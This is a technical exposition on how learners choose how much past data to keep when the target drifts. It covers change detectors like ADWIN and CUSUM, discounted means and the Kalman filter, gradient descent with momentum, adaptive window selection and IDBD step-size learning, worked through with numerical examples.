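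In the coin example with 10,000 flips, the last 100 flips average 0.57 and the 9,900 before them average 0.501. This gap is well below the threshold for that split, 0.41, so ADWIN keeps all the flips. ADWIN is also slow to detect real changes. Suppose the chance of heads jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 after 10,000 flips, with δ set for a run of 20,000. The threshold falls to the expected gap of 0.1 only about 3,900 flips after the jump. With δ = 0.002, this takes about 460 flips, but the guarantee against false cuts no longer holds.

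Such delays do limited harm. Komiyama and colleagues prove that if the mean jumps M times during T observations, ADWIN's total absolute error is at most of order √(MT), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the size of the jumps. If ADWIN still hasn't dropped the older data after c observations have arrived since a jump, the means of the old and new data must differ by less than the threshold. The old data can therefore bias the estimate by at most the order of 1/√c, about the size of the noise in a mean of the c new observations.

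### Drift too slow to trigger an alarm

Gradual drift is harder to detect because no single moment separates old data from new. Suppose the mean moves by at most b per observation. Across a window of n observations, the two halves can differ by an amount proportional to bn, while the threshold for the two halves is proportional to 1/√n. The drift becomes visible when these are about equal, which gives

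bn ≈ 1/√n, or n ≈ b^(−2/3).

Komiyama and colleagues prove that, with high probability, ADWIN's window grows to order b^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. By then the mean has moved by about b × b^(−2/3) = b^(1/3), and they show that ADWIN's average error is also of this order. Their result covers any path that moves by at most b per step, whereas the informal argument in the 2007 paper covered only drift along a straight line.

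The logarithmic factors can matter a great deal. For the worn coin, whose chance of heads climbs from 0.50 to 0.60 over 10,000 flips, b is 0.00001 and b^(−2/3) is about 2,150. But with δ = 1/T³, the expected gap between the halves doesn't reach the threshold until the window holds about 16,400 flips. After 10,000 flips the gap is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.105, so ADWIN will almost certainly have kept every flip. Its estimate is then the all-time mean, about 0.05 too low. A plain window of the last 1,000 flips, which uses no test for change, would have a typical error of 0.017, about a third as large. Some learners therefore choose their window by its predictive accuracy instead of waiting for a test to detect a change.

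Comparing two recent windows works even less well here. For neighbouring windows of 100 flips, the wear creates an expected gap of 0.001, but the noise in that gap has a standard deviation of 0.07. Waiting does not help, because the older window moves along with the newer one. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* points out that such a detector can miss even a sudden change if it keeps no earlier evidence, because the expected gap returns to zero once both windows contain only data from after the change.

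### False alarms from correlated data

All the thresholds so far are for independent observations. For blocks of 100 flips, the 5% rule allows the block mean to differ from one half by up to 0.098. The repeating coin's block means have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so about half of all its blocks set off a false alarm.

CUSUM is even more sensitive to correlation, because its run length depends exponentially on the threshold. Suppose Gaussian noise has the same correlation of 0.8 between neighbours as the repeating coin. This implies nine times the variance, and if we approximate S by a random walk with that variance, the run length grows like e^(h/9) instead of e^h. The threshold of 5.1, which gave one false alarm per 10,000 independent observations, now gives roughly one per 100.

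ADWIN has a wider margin, but it can still be too narrow. When ADWIN compares the last 500 flips of a 10,000-flip record with the rest, its strict threshold is a gap of 0.20 between the two averages. That is nine standard deviations of the gap for a fair coin but only three for the repeating coin, so false cuts become likely over a long record with many possible splits.

One remedy is to model the correlation and monitor the forecast errors. In a first-order autoregression with long-run mean μ and correlation φ, the errors

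xₙ − μ − φ(xₙ₋₁ − μ)

are independent as long as nothing changes, so the usual thresholds apply to them. But a shift of d in the mean moves later forecast errors by only (1 − φ)d. With φ = 0.8, d = 0.2 and σ = 1, each observation carries a ninth of the information it would carry if the data were independent. A CUSUM on the forecast errors, tuned to one false alarm per 10,000, takes about 1,040 observations to find the change, compared with 217 for independent data.

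Observations don't always need to be fully independent. For values between 0 and 1, Saha and Ramdas use a betting account that remains valid if each observation has the same expected value given everything before it, even if its spread depends on the past. The repeating coin fails this condition, since after a head the expected value of the next flip is 0.9. For such sequences, they build a separate detector for changes in the probabilities of moving between two states.

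This is harder if the learner has to estimate φ from a record that may already contain a change. A shift in the mean makes neighbouring observations resemble each other, because most neighbouring pairs fall on the same side of the shift. If independent noise with σ = 1 has a mean of 0 in the first half of a record and 2 in the second, the estimated correlation between neighbours is about 0.5. A detector that uses this estimate treats part of the change as correlation and takes longer to raise the alarm.

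## How much of the past should be kept when the rate of drift is known?

A learner that knows how fast its target moves does not have to wait for a test to detect the drift. It can set its memory in advance. Suppose each observation is the current target plus independent noise,

xₙ = θₙ + noise,

where θₙ is the target at step n and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². An average of past observations then has two sources of error. The noise contributes a variance that falls as the memory gets longer. *Lag* is the error that comes from outdated observations, which measured the target where it used to be, and it usually grows with the memory. The noise is independent of the target's path, so the expected squared error is the variance plus the expected squared lag.

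### Steady drift

If the target rises by b at every step, an observation from k steps ago is too low by bk on average. The lag of any average is therefore b times the average age of its observations. For a window the average age is (w − 1)/2, which gives

squared error = σ²/w + b²(w − 1)²/4 ≈ σ²/w + b²w²/4.

The derivative of the last expression, −σ²/w² + b²w/2, is zero at

w = (2σ²/b²)^(1/3).

With σ = 1 and b = 0.001, the target takes 1,000 steps to move by one standard deviation of the noise. The best window holds about 126 observations and has a squared error of about 0.012. Noise accounts for two thirds of this error and lag for one third, and the split is the same for any values of σ and b. If the target drifts eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and its squared error is four times as large.

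For the discounted mean, the same calculation gives

squared error = σ²a/(2 − a) + b²(1 − a)²/a² ≈ σ²a/2 + b²/a²,

and the best step size is a = (4b²/σ²)^(1/3). In the example this is 0.0159, an effective memory of 125 observations, and the squared error is again about 0.012. The two tie because, as before, equal noise means equal average age, and under steady drift nothing else affects the error.

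The all-time mean is the best of the three for about the first 126 observations. After 10,000 observations, it lags by 5 units and has a squared error of 25. For the worn coin, the formula gives a window of 1,710 flips and a typical error of 0.015, compared with 0.05 for the all-time mean.

The cube root also appears when the learner estimates many numbers at once. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (Singh, 2026) studies regression on a stream, where the learner discounts old data at a fixed rate. The best discount rate is (4ν²/(σ²d))^(1/3), where ν² measures the drift per step by its effect on predictions and d is the effective number of parameters. More parameters mean more noise to average out, so for the same ν², a model with 1,000 effective parameters should have a memory ten times as long as a model with one.

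A learner that knows the drift is steady can do better than any of these averages by fitting a straight line to the data and using the line's latest value as the estimate. This estimate has no lag, and its variance is about 4σ²/w. In the example, it becomes more accurate than the best average after about 340 observations and keeps improving. But if the target stops or reverses direction, the line overshoots.

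### Random-walk drift and the Kalman filter

If the target takes an independent random step each time, with mean zero and variance q², it follows a random walk. Economists studied this model early. In 1956 Milton Friedman proposed that people forecast their income with a discounted mean of past income, a rule that seemed plausible but had no derivation. QuantEcon's online lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* recounts how John Muth worked backwards in 1960 to find a process for which Friedman's rule gives the best linear forecast, which was a random walk observed with independent noise.

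The Kalman filter gives a short derivation. Let P be the variance of the learner's error about θₙ just before it sees xₙ. If the learner corrects its estimate by a fraction K of the latest forecast error, the new error variance is

(1 − K)²P + K²σ².

This is smallest at K = P/(P + σ²), where it equals Kσ². The target then takes another step, which raises the variance to Kσ² + q². In the steady state this is P again. Since Kσ² also equals (1 − K)P, we can replace P by Kσ²/(1 − K), and the condition becomes

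K²/(1 − K) = q²/σ².

The step size K is now constant, so the filter is exactly a discounted mean. If the noise and the target's steps are Gaussian, no other estimator based on past data has a smaller expected squared error. Otherwise, it is the best linear estimator.

There is another route to the same equation. Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, writes the change from one observation to the next as the target's step plus the new noise minus the old noise. Its variance is q² + 2σ², and the covariance between neighbouring changes is −σ². For a discounted mean with forecast errors eₙ, the update rule makes the same change equal to eₙ − (1 − K)eₙ₋₁. The best linear forecast leaves errors that are uncorrelated with each other. If their variance is s², the two descriptions agree when

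(1 − K)s² = σ² and (1 + (1 − K)²)s² = q² + 2σ².

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the condition on K again.

When the standard deviation of the steps, q, is small compared with that of the noise, σ, K is close to q/σ. With σ = 1 and q = 0.01, K is 0.00995, the effective memory is 200 observations and the squared error is about 0.0100. In QuantEcon's example the target moves much faster, with q = 1 and σ = 5, so K is 0.181 and the effective memory is only about 10 observations.

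The filter's step size is larger before it reaches the steady state. A learner that starts with no information uses a step size of 1, then about 1/2 and 1/3, as the all-time mean would. In the example with q = 0.01, the step size is about 0.013 at the 100th observation and then levels off at 0.00995.

For a window, each step of the random walk causes lag through the observations made before it. The latest step is missing from w − 1 of the w observations, the one before from w − 2, and so on. The steps are independent, so their variances add:

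q²((1/w)² + (2/w)² + … + ((w − 1)/w)²) ≈ q²w/3.

The total error σ²/w + q²w/3 is smallest at w = √3σ/q. In the example, this gives a window of about 173 observations and a squared error of 0.0115, about 15% higher than the Kalman filter's. The all-time mean has a squared error of 0.33 after 10,000 steps and still rising.

The discounted mean does better than the window because of how it spreads its weights. For small a, its expected squared lag is about q²/(2a). If its effective memory is w, this equals q²w/4, three quarters of the expected squared lag of a window with the same memory. The discounted mean gives the newest observation about twice the weight that the window does. It also keeps some very old observations, but these are less misleading than under steady drift because a random walk often doubles back.

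An error in the assumed drift rate adds little to the squared error of the average unless the error in the rate is large. The table shows the squared error, calculated from the approximate formulas, as a multiple of the lowest possible for the same kind of average. The multiples are the same for windows and discounted means.

| Memory compared with the best | Steady drift | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
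| One tenth | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Half | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| Double | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| Ten times | 33 | 5.1 |

Under steady drift, a memory that is far too long does much more harm than one that is far too short, because a longer memory means a smaller step size, and the lag grows quickly as the step size shrinks. In *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020) show that, for a broad class of learning rules with step size a, the squared lag is proportional to 1/a² if the target's steps have a preferred direction, but to 1/a if they average zero. They simulated both cases with five learners that pooled their estimates. Making the step size ten times as large cut the squared error by a factor of 100 when the drift had a direction and by a factor of 10 when it had none. In the latter case, noise made the error rise again beyond a certain step size.

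Even a slight tendency to move in one direction therefore matters. With a = 0.01 and random steps of 0.01, a steady drift of 0.0007 per step would add as much squared lag as the random steps do, although it is a fourteenth of their size.

### Sudden jumps

Suppose the target has been still for a long time and then jumps by J. After k new observations, the window mean lags the target by J(1 − k/w), and the discounted mean lags it by J(1 − a)ᵏ. The table compares a window of 199 observations, a discounted mean with a step size of 0.01, which has the same effective memory, and an all-time mean that already contained 10,000 observations when the target jumped.

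| Observations since the jump | Window, w = 199 | Discounted mean, a = 0.01 | All-time mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 75% | 61% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 37% | 99.0% |
| 199 | 0% | 13.5% | 98.0% |
| 460 | 0% | 1% | 95.6% |

The discounted mean is closer to the new target for the first 158 observations after a jump, and the window is closer after that. After 199 observations, the window contains no old data, but the discounted mean still gives old data 13.5% of its weight. How much this matters depends on the size of the jump. With σ = 1, the noise in both averages has a standard deviation of 0.071. The discounted mean's lag falls below that level about 260 observations after a jump of 1. After a jump of 100 it takes about 720, while the window still needs only 199. An average that drops old data completely is therefore better for large jumps, such as those caused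 by a sensor fault.

Summed over all the steps after the jump, the lag is 99J for both averages. The squared lag sums to 66J² for the window and 49J² for the discounted mean. These sums explain the earlier results. Steady drift is a jump of b at every step, always in the same direction, so the lags add up to 99b for both averages. In a random walk the jumps have random directions, so only the squared lags add up, and the discounted mean's total is again about three quarters of the window's.

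By the same reasoning, jumps of size 1 with random signs, 10,000 steps apart, cause as much squared lag on average as a random walk with q² = 1/10,000. This is the random walk from the earlier example, so the best constant step size is again 0.00995 and the average squared error 0.00995. But a learner that knew when each jump happened could simply restart its all-time mean. Its average squared error would be

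(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000)/10,000 ≈ 0.00098,

about a tenth as much. For rare jumps, knowing their dates is worth far more than knowing their average rate.

### When only a speed limit is known

Often the learner knows only that the target moves by at most D per step. The worst case for a window is steady movement in one direction, so the learner can safely use the steady-drift formula with b = D. The typical error is then at most about 1.1 × (σ²D)^(1/3). *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives the same orders as for ADWIN, up to a logarithmic factor, with D^(−2/3) for the window and D^(1/3) for the error. It cites a 1997 result by Barve and Long that no method can improve on this order of error.

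A comparison of two possible histories shows why. In one, the target stays at zero. In the other, it starts to rise n steps ago and has risen by D per step since. With Gaussian noise, even the best test separates the two histories by only about

√(D² + (2D)² + … + (nD)²)/σ ≈ √(D²n³/3)/σ

standard deviations. This equals one when n = (3σ²/D²)^(1/3), so no learner can reliably tell the histories apart at that point. But their current targets already differ by nD = (3σ²D)^(1/3), and any estimate must be off by at least half of that in one of them. With σ = 1 and D = 0.001, the histories are hard to distinguish for 144 steps, and by then the targets differ by 0.144.

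The shape of the weights has little effect on the worst-case error. The best fixed weights decrease linearly with age, reaching zero at (6σ²/D²)^(1/3) steps, or 182 steps in this example. They reduce the worst-case squared error by 8%, from 0.0119 to 0.0110.

A speed limit treats a target that moves only once in the same way as one that moves at every step. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, instead measures the total squared movement W, the sum of the squares of all the target's moves. A single jump of 1 adds 1 to W, while the same distance in 10,000 equal steps adds only 0.0001. For a discounted mean that starts at the true target, the total squared error over T steps is at most

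aσ²T + W/a²,

which the best step size reduces to less than 2(σ²T)^(2/3)W^(1/3). Khodadadian also proves a lower bound of the same order for Gaussian noise and a moderate range of W. It holds even for estimators that see all the observations, including future ones, before they estimate anything. Seeing the future can still improve the constant. For a slow random walk it halves the squared error, because the later data supply a second estimate about as accurate as the one from the past.

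The two bounds are of the same order, but their constants differ by a factor of 8,192. The upper bound can also be far above the error a learner actually incurs. For a random walk with σ = 1 and q = 0.01, W is about 0.0001 per step and the guarantee allows a squared error of 0.093 per step, while the Kalman filter's squared error is 0.00995. The guarantee must also cover steady drift of 0.01 per step, which has the same W but gives even the best discounted mean a squared error of about 0.055.

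The same analysis covers correlated noise by multiplying σ² in the bound by the earlier factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 9 when the correlation φ is 0.8. With this correlation and a steady drift of 0.001, the best window grows from 126 to about 262 observations, and the squared error rises from 0.012 to about 0.05. Khodadadian shows that the bound overstates this increase in error when the correlation lasts longer than the learner's memory.

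### Tracking by gradient descent

Gradient descent makes the same trade-off. For a single number m with the loss (m − x)²/2, a gradient step of size a is the same as the update of the discounted mean. A model with many parameters has a different memory in each direction. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the optimum by 1 − ah, so the learner in effect keeps a discounted mean with step size ah. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, the memory is about a hundred times as long.

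Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove a bound for losses whose curvature always lies between c and C. Let σ² now bound the variance of the gradient noise, and let D² bound the expected squared movement of the optimum per step. For a constant step size a of at most 1/(2C), the expected squared distance to the optimum after t steps is at most a constant multiple of

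(1 − ca)ᵗ × (initial distance)² + aσ²/c + (D/(ca))².

The first term is what remains of the starting error. The other two are the noise and the squared lag, and they remain however long the learner runs. Their sum is smallest at

a = (2D²/(cσ²))^(1/3),

unless this exceeds the limit of 1/(2C). If it does, drift is so strong relative to noise that the learner should take the largest step allowed. This happens when D/σ is at least √(c/(16C³)).

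When drift is weaker, the best long-run step size is small, and a learner that uses it from the start approaches the optimum slowly. In the steady-drift example, the best constant step size is 0.0159. If the first estimate is 100 units off, that starting error takes about 430 observations to fall to 0.1. If the learner instead uses steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on until they reach 0.0159, the first observation removes the starting error. By the 63rd observation, the squared error is about 0.017, close to the long-run value of 0.012.

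Cutler and colleagues prove that a decaying step size gives a similar advantage for gradient descent. Their schedule starts at 1/(2C). It holds the step size constant for a while, moves it halfway towards the best long-run value, and repeats. The first stage lasts longer the further away the learner starts. After that, each stage is at least as long as the one before, because smaller steps need more time to take effect. Let E be the lowest achievable sum of the noise and lag terms. With a constant step size, the time to get within a constant factor of E is of order

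(σ²/(c²E)) × log((initial distance)²/E).

With the schedule, it is of order

(C/c) × log((initial distance)²/E) + σ²/(c²E).

The logarithm no longer multiplies the large factor σ²/(c²E), so the schedule is faster when the learner starts far from the target and drift is slow. The steps must stop shrinking at the best long-run value because the target keeps moving. Shrinking the steps doesn't help a learner that is already tracking well. Both estimates concern averages over many runs. Because a real data stream occurs only once, Cutler and colleagues also prove versions that hold with high probability in a single run, under stronger assumptions about the noise and the drift.

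Their bounds use one number, D, for drift at all times. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) replaces it with a discounted sum of the target's squared moves, which gives older moves less weight. A burst of movement long ago then hardly affects the bound, just as it hardly affects the learner.

### Does momentum help?

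The same paper studies *momentum*, a common change to gradient descent that adds a fraction β of the previous move to each new one. With a constant gradient, the moves build up to 1/(1 − β) times their original size, so momentum raises the effective step size from a to a/(1 − β). Sahu and colleagues derive an upper bound in which the noise term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − β) and the lag term does not shrink. They also prove a lower bound showing that, after a change, a learner with fixed momentum must lag for on the order of (C/c)/(1 − β) steps.

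That lower bound applies only to step sizes up to a limit proportional to (1 − β)²/C. Within that limit, heavy momentum requires very small steps, which would cause lag on their own. The experiments went beyond the range the theory covers and compared learners with and without momentum at the same step size a. The target had 100 parameters and moved by 0.01 per step. The table shows some of the results for the lowest noise level, next to the steady-drift formula σ²a/2 + b²/a² with the effective step size in place of a. The formula column assumes a curvature of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1 for each parameter.

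| Step size a | Momentum β | Effective step a/(1 − β) | Reported squared error | Steady-drift formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

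Learners with the same effective step size have almost the same error, whatever their momentum. At a = 0.05, momentum of 0.5 raises the error from 0.29 to 0.50, but plain gradient descent with twice the step size does no better. Momentum lowers the error when a = 0.01, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to noise suppression. The formula suggests instead that momentum helps because a step of 0.01 is too small for this drift. Doubling the step cuts the squared lag from 1 to 0.25, while the noise term rises only from 0.05 to 0.10.

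The fit is also odd, because the paper describes the target's path as a random walk, for which the formula would give an error of about 0.055 in the first row instead of 1.05. The simulated target may have moved more steadily than the description implies. Either way, these results are stronger evidence that the effective step size has to suit the drift than that momentum itself is harmful.

The bound for Adam by Sahu and colleagues contains the same discounted sum of past moves. Its term for outdated gradients does not go to zero even when the target stands still, so the bound is probably loose. Comparing it with the bound for plain gradient descent can suggest when gradient descent might track better, but because both are upper bounds, the comparison cannot show which method has the smaller error.

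The effect of momentum also depends on how often the data contain a given kind of example. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Muon, a training rule for the weight matrices of large language models that evens out the size of each update across directions. Muon computes the direction of each update from a discounted mean of the gradients. With a fixed network, averaging with factor β reduces noise as much as multiplying the batch size by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is again the effective memory of the discounted mean.

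For a rare kind of example, the memory should be much longer than the typical gap between its appearances but much shorter than the time over which the network changes, which is on the order of one over the learning rate. If the example appears in one batch out of ten and the learning rate is 0.001, the memory should be well above 10 updates and well below 1,000. A shorter memory is enough for common examples. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest combining fast and slow momentum, with longer memory for directions that are rare and change slowly.

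## How can a learner choose its memory when the drift is unknown?

The formulas for the best memory all require the rate of the drift and usually its form, but a learner rarely knows either. It can't measure the drift directly, because it sees each position of the target only once and through noise, but it can compare averages over windows of different lengths. These averages differ only by noise if the target has stood still, so if the average over a long window differs from the average over a short one by more than noise would explain, the long window probably contains outdated observations.

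### Comparing windows of different lengths

Han and colleagues turn this idea into a rule. Write mₖ for the mean of the last k observations and sₖ for its *noise allowance*, a limit that the noise in that mean will rarely exceed. For each window, the learner finds the largest disagreement with any shorter window, beyond what noise allows:

gₖ = the largest value of |mₖ − mᵢ| − (sₖ + sᵢ) over all i < k, or zero if no value is positive.

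The learner then picks the window with the smallest gₖ + sₖ, where gₖ estimates the error from outdated data and sₖ bounds the error from noise.

Suppose a learner compares four windows of coin flips and uses a noise allowance of 1/√k for a window of k flips, which is two standard errors for a fair coin.

| Window k | Mean | Noise allowance | Excess disagreement gₖ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
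| 16 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1,024 | 0.40 | 0.031 | 0.086 | 0.118 |

The first three means agree within their allowances, so each longer window is better than the one before. The last 1,024 flips disagree with the last 256 by 0.18, and noise accounts for only 0.094 of that. The rule therefore picks 256 flips and estimates a 58% chance of heads. (The other 768 flips average 0.34, so the coin has probably changed.)

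The rule can keep a window even when it detects some drift. If the mean of all 1,024 flips had been 0.46, the disagreement would have exceeded the allowances by 0.026. The total would have been 0.058, slightly less than for 256 flips, because the longer window would have removed more error through averaging than it added through outdated data.

To see what the rule guarantees, let Δₖ be the furthest the target has been from its current value during the last k observations. If every mean stays within its noise allowance, then

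error of the chosen mean ≤ 3 × the smallest value of (Δₖ + sₖ).

Without the factor of 3, the right-hand side would be the error bound for a learner that knew the target's whole path and picked the best window.

The proof starts from the fact that the mean of window k lies within Δₖ + sₖ of the current target. If k is the longer of two windows, their means therefore differ by at most 2Δₖ plus their noise allowances, so gₖ is at most 2Δₖ. Let k be the best window, and suppose the rule chose a longer one, c. By the definition of g, the two means differ by at most g꜀ + s꜀ + sₖ. The rule chose c because g꜀ + s꜀ is no larger than gₖ + sₖ, which is at most 2Δₖ + sₖ. Adding the best window's error, which is at most Δₖ + sₖ, shows that the error of c is at most 3Δₖ + 3sₖ. If the rule chose a window c shorter than k, its error is at most Δ꜀ + s꜀, which by similar steps is at most 3Δₖ + sₖ.

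If the target jumped some time ago and has stood still since, the rule does nearly as well as an average of everything since the jump. If the target moves by at most D per step, the error is of order D^(1/3) up to a logarithmic factor, and the learner doesn't need to know D. With this rule, the learner also reconsiders the whole record each time, whereas ADWIN permanently drops the data it cuts.

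The guarantee requires allowances that hold for all windows at once, and these are much wider than 1/√k. Han and colleagues use

sₖ = v√(2 log(2/δ)/k) + 8M log(2/δ)/(3(k − 1)),

where v is the standard deviation of the observations in the window, M is the range of possible values and δ controls the chance of failure. To cover every window in a record of 1,024 flips with 95% confidence, δ must be 0.05/(3 × 1,024). The allowance is then 0.27 for 256 flips and 0.105 for 1,024. Together they exceed the disagreement of 0.18, so the rule would keep all 1,024 flips. In their experiments, Han and colleagues set M to 0 and δ to 0.1, which leaves an allowance of about 2.4 standard errors. With that allowance the example gives 256 again, but the proof no longer covers it.

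### Choosing among models

Those experiments use the rule to choose among prediction models. For two models, the learner applies the rule to the difference between their losses on each past observation, and picks the model with the lower average loss in the chosen window. With more than two models, it runs a knockout tournament. Using the difference has an advantage over judging each model separately, because a hard period may raise both losses and leave the difference unchanged, in which case the learner can use a long window even though the losses drift.

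One dataset contained 118,883 machine-learning preprints from 200 weeks, and the task was to estimate the share of deep-learning papers in the current week. The candidates were averages over the last 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 weeks, each using 15 papers a week, and the learner chose among these averages using five other papers a week. The other dataset contained 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months. The candidates were ten models of the logarithm of the price, five from each of two standard methods that combine many decision trees. Each method's five models were trained on different windows. The table compares the adaptive rule with fixed windows for judging the candidates.

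| Periods used to judge the candidates | Preprints: squared error × 1,000 | Apartments: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The share of deep-learning preprints drifted slowly, which favoured long windows, while Dubai apartment prices changed abruptly. The adaptive rule protected against a bad choice of window, but its error was 41% above that of the best fixed window for the preprints and 3% above it for the apartments. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, though nobody could have known that in advance.

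### Doubling until the data disagree

*An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes a learner that makes fewer comparisons. The learner starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling its window. At each stage it compares the last r observations with the last 2r, and it stops at r if the two differ by more than 4S(r), where S(r) is the noise allowance. With 10,000 observations, it makes at most 13 comparisons.

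The threshold follows from an error bound of 21S(r) plus the drift error. Doubling the window cuts S(r) by about 29%, which lowers the first part of the bound by 6.15S(r). If the two windows disagree by at most 4S(r), their true averages differ by at most 4S(r) plus the two noise allowances, or about 5.7S(r). This is less than 6.15S(r), so doubling can't raise the bound. If they disagree by more than 4S(r), the target must have been more than S(r) away from its current value at some point in the last 2r observations, so a longer window couldn't have a much better bound.

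When the data are i.i.d., the learner keeps at least half of them, and adapting adds only a factor of order log T inside a logarithm, where T is the number of observations. But the thresholds are wide, so the learner can be slow to detect a change. With S(r) = 1/√r, a sudden jump of J in the mean makes neighbouring windows disagree by at most J/2, so the learner can't detect it until about 64/J² observations later. For a coin whose probability of heads jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, this is 6,400 flips. In the four-window example, the learner would keep all 1,024 flips if the older 768 were evenly mixed.

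Mazzetto and Upfal's method also works beyond single averages, for a learner that chooses among many possible classifiers. Such a learner needs an accurate estimate of every classifier's error rate, so the method compares two windows using the classifier whose error rate differs most between them. When that difference is small, the longer window is safe for every classifier. The paper works this out for classification and linear regression. It answers the question, which Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang left open in 2019, of whether a learner could choose its window this way without knowing the drift.

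A learner can even choose a window without ever seeing the right answers. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, consider several unreliable labellers who vote +1 or −1 on each item, with accuracies that may drift. If their errors are independent, the average product of two labellers' votes is (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. Suppose that these averages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for labellers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. Then

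(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64,

so the first labeller is right 90% of the time, assuming that all three do better than chance. The method chooses its window by comparing these averages, which need only the votes. In tests with synthetic data, images and video, it stayed accurate as the rate of drift changed, while fixed windows did not do so consistently.

### From averages to fitted models

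When the learner fits a model rather than an average, it should compare windows by their predictions, because two sets of parameters can be far apart and still predict equally well. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Huang and Wang, 2023) gives a method that fits a model to each candidate window and tests it on the data in every shorter window. A window fails if its model has a much higher loss on a shorter window's data than the model fitted to that shorter window. The learner uses the longest window that passes all its tests.

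For a single mean with the loss (m − x)²/2, the difference in loss on the last i observations is exactly

(mₖ − mᵢ)²/2,

so the test is again a comparison of two averages. With a threshold of 2/i, a window fails when its mean differs from that of the last i observations by more than 2/√i. In the four-window example, 1,024 flips fail against 256, since 0.18 is more than 0.125, and the learner again keeps 256. The general thresholds fall as 1/i when the loss curves upwards around a single best answer, as it does here. Without that curvature they fall only as 1/√i.

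If the candidate windows double in length, the learner fits about log₂ n models at step n. To save memory, the online version discards any observation that falls outside the chosen window, so its window can grow by at most one period per step. Huang and Wang prove that the learner needs no information about the drift to achieve a total excess loss of the best possible order, up to logarithmic factors.

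A window gives each observation full weight or none. In *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, Brock and Nagler (2026) analyse models fitted with arbitrary weights, including discounted ones. They split the excess loss into a learning error, which depends on noise and the complexity of the model, and a drift error, which depends on how the weights interact with changes in the source. The effective sample size, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, governs the learning error. For a discounted mean, this is the effective memory. They also allow the model's complexity to depend on the weights, because a short memory can support only a simple model.

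Their bound on the learning error holds for all weights in a given class at once. It therefore remains valid if the learner tries many weightings on past data and keeps the one that predicted best. It also covers correlated observations, and multiplies the leading noise term by

1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …,

where ρₖ measures the dependence between observations k steps apart. For the repeating coin, this is the familiar factor of 9. Earlier bounds became much weaker when correlations faded slowly, but under suitable conditions this one keeps the same rate as for i.i.d. data. The drift error, however, depends on the unknown path of the source, so the theory describes the balance that good weights must strike but does not provide a rule for finding them.

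### Learning the step size

All these methods need stored observations. *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (Sutton, 1992) introduced incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), which needs only two extra numbers for each weight in a model. IDBD learns the step size from the errors as they arrive.

For a target that follows a random walk, the errors of the best discounted mean are uncorrelated. If the step size is too small, the estimate trails behind the target and successive errors tend to have the same sign. If it is too large, the estimate overreacts to noise, and successive errors tend to have opposite signs. IDBD raises the step size when successive corrections agree and lowers it when they conflict. For a single mean m, the update is

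error = x − m,
β = old β + η × error × h,
a = exp(β),
m = old m + a × error,
h = (1 − a) × (old h) + a × error.

Here a is the step size, β is its logarithm, h is a fading record of recent corrections, and η is a *meta-step size* that controls how fast the step size changes. Suppose a = 0.1, η = 0.1 and h = 0, and the first error is 1. Then h becomes 0.1. If the next error is also 1, β rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the step size grows by about 1%. A next error of −1 would instead shrink it by about 1%.

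The update adjusts β by gradient descent on the squared error. The record h is the derivative of the estimate m with respect to β, so it shows how much m would differ now if β had been slightly larger all along. The loss error²/2 therefore has the derivative −error × h, and moving β in the opposite direction gives the second line of the update. In a model with many inputs, each weight has its own β and h, so some weights can learn quickly while others hardly move.

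### IDBD in the Half-Moon World

Koop tested a version of IDBD in the Half-Moon World, where an agent predicts the colour of its region from one adjustable number. The agent looked on half of its steps. In a fine search over fixed step sizes, those between 4.25 and 5.5 gave the lowest losses. Starting from step sizes between 0.1 and 10, IDBD always settled between 4.7 and 4.9, though it took about 500,000 looks to get there from the smallest starting value.

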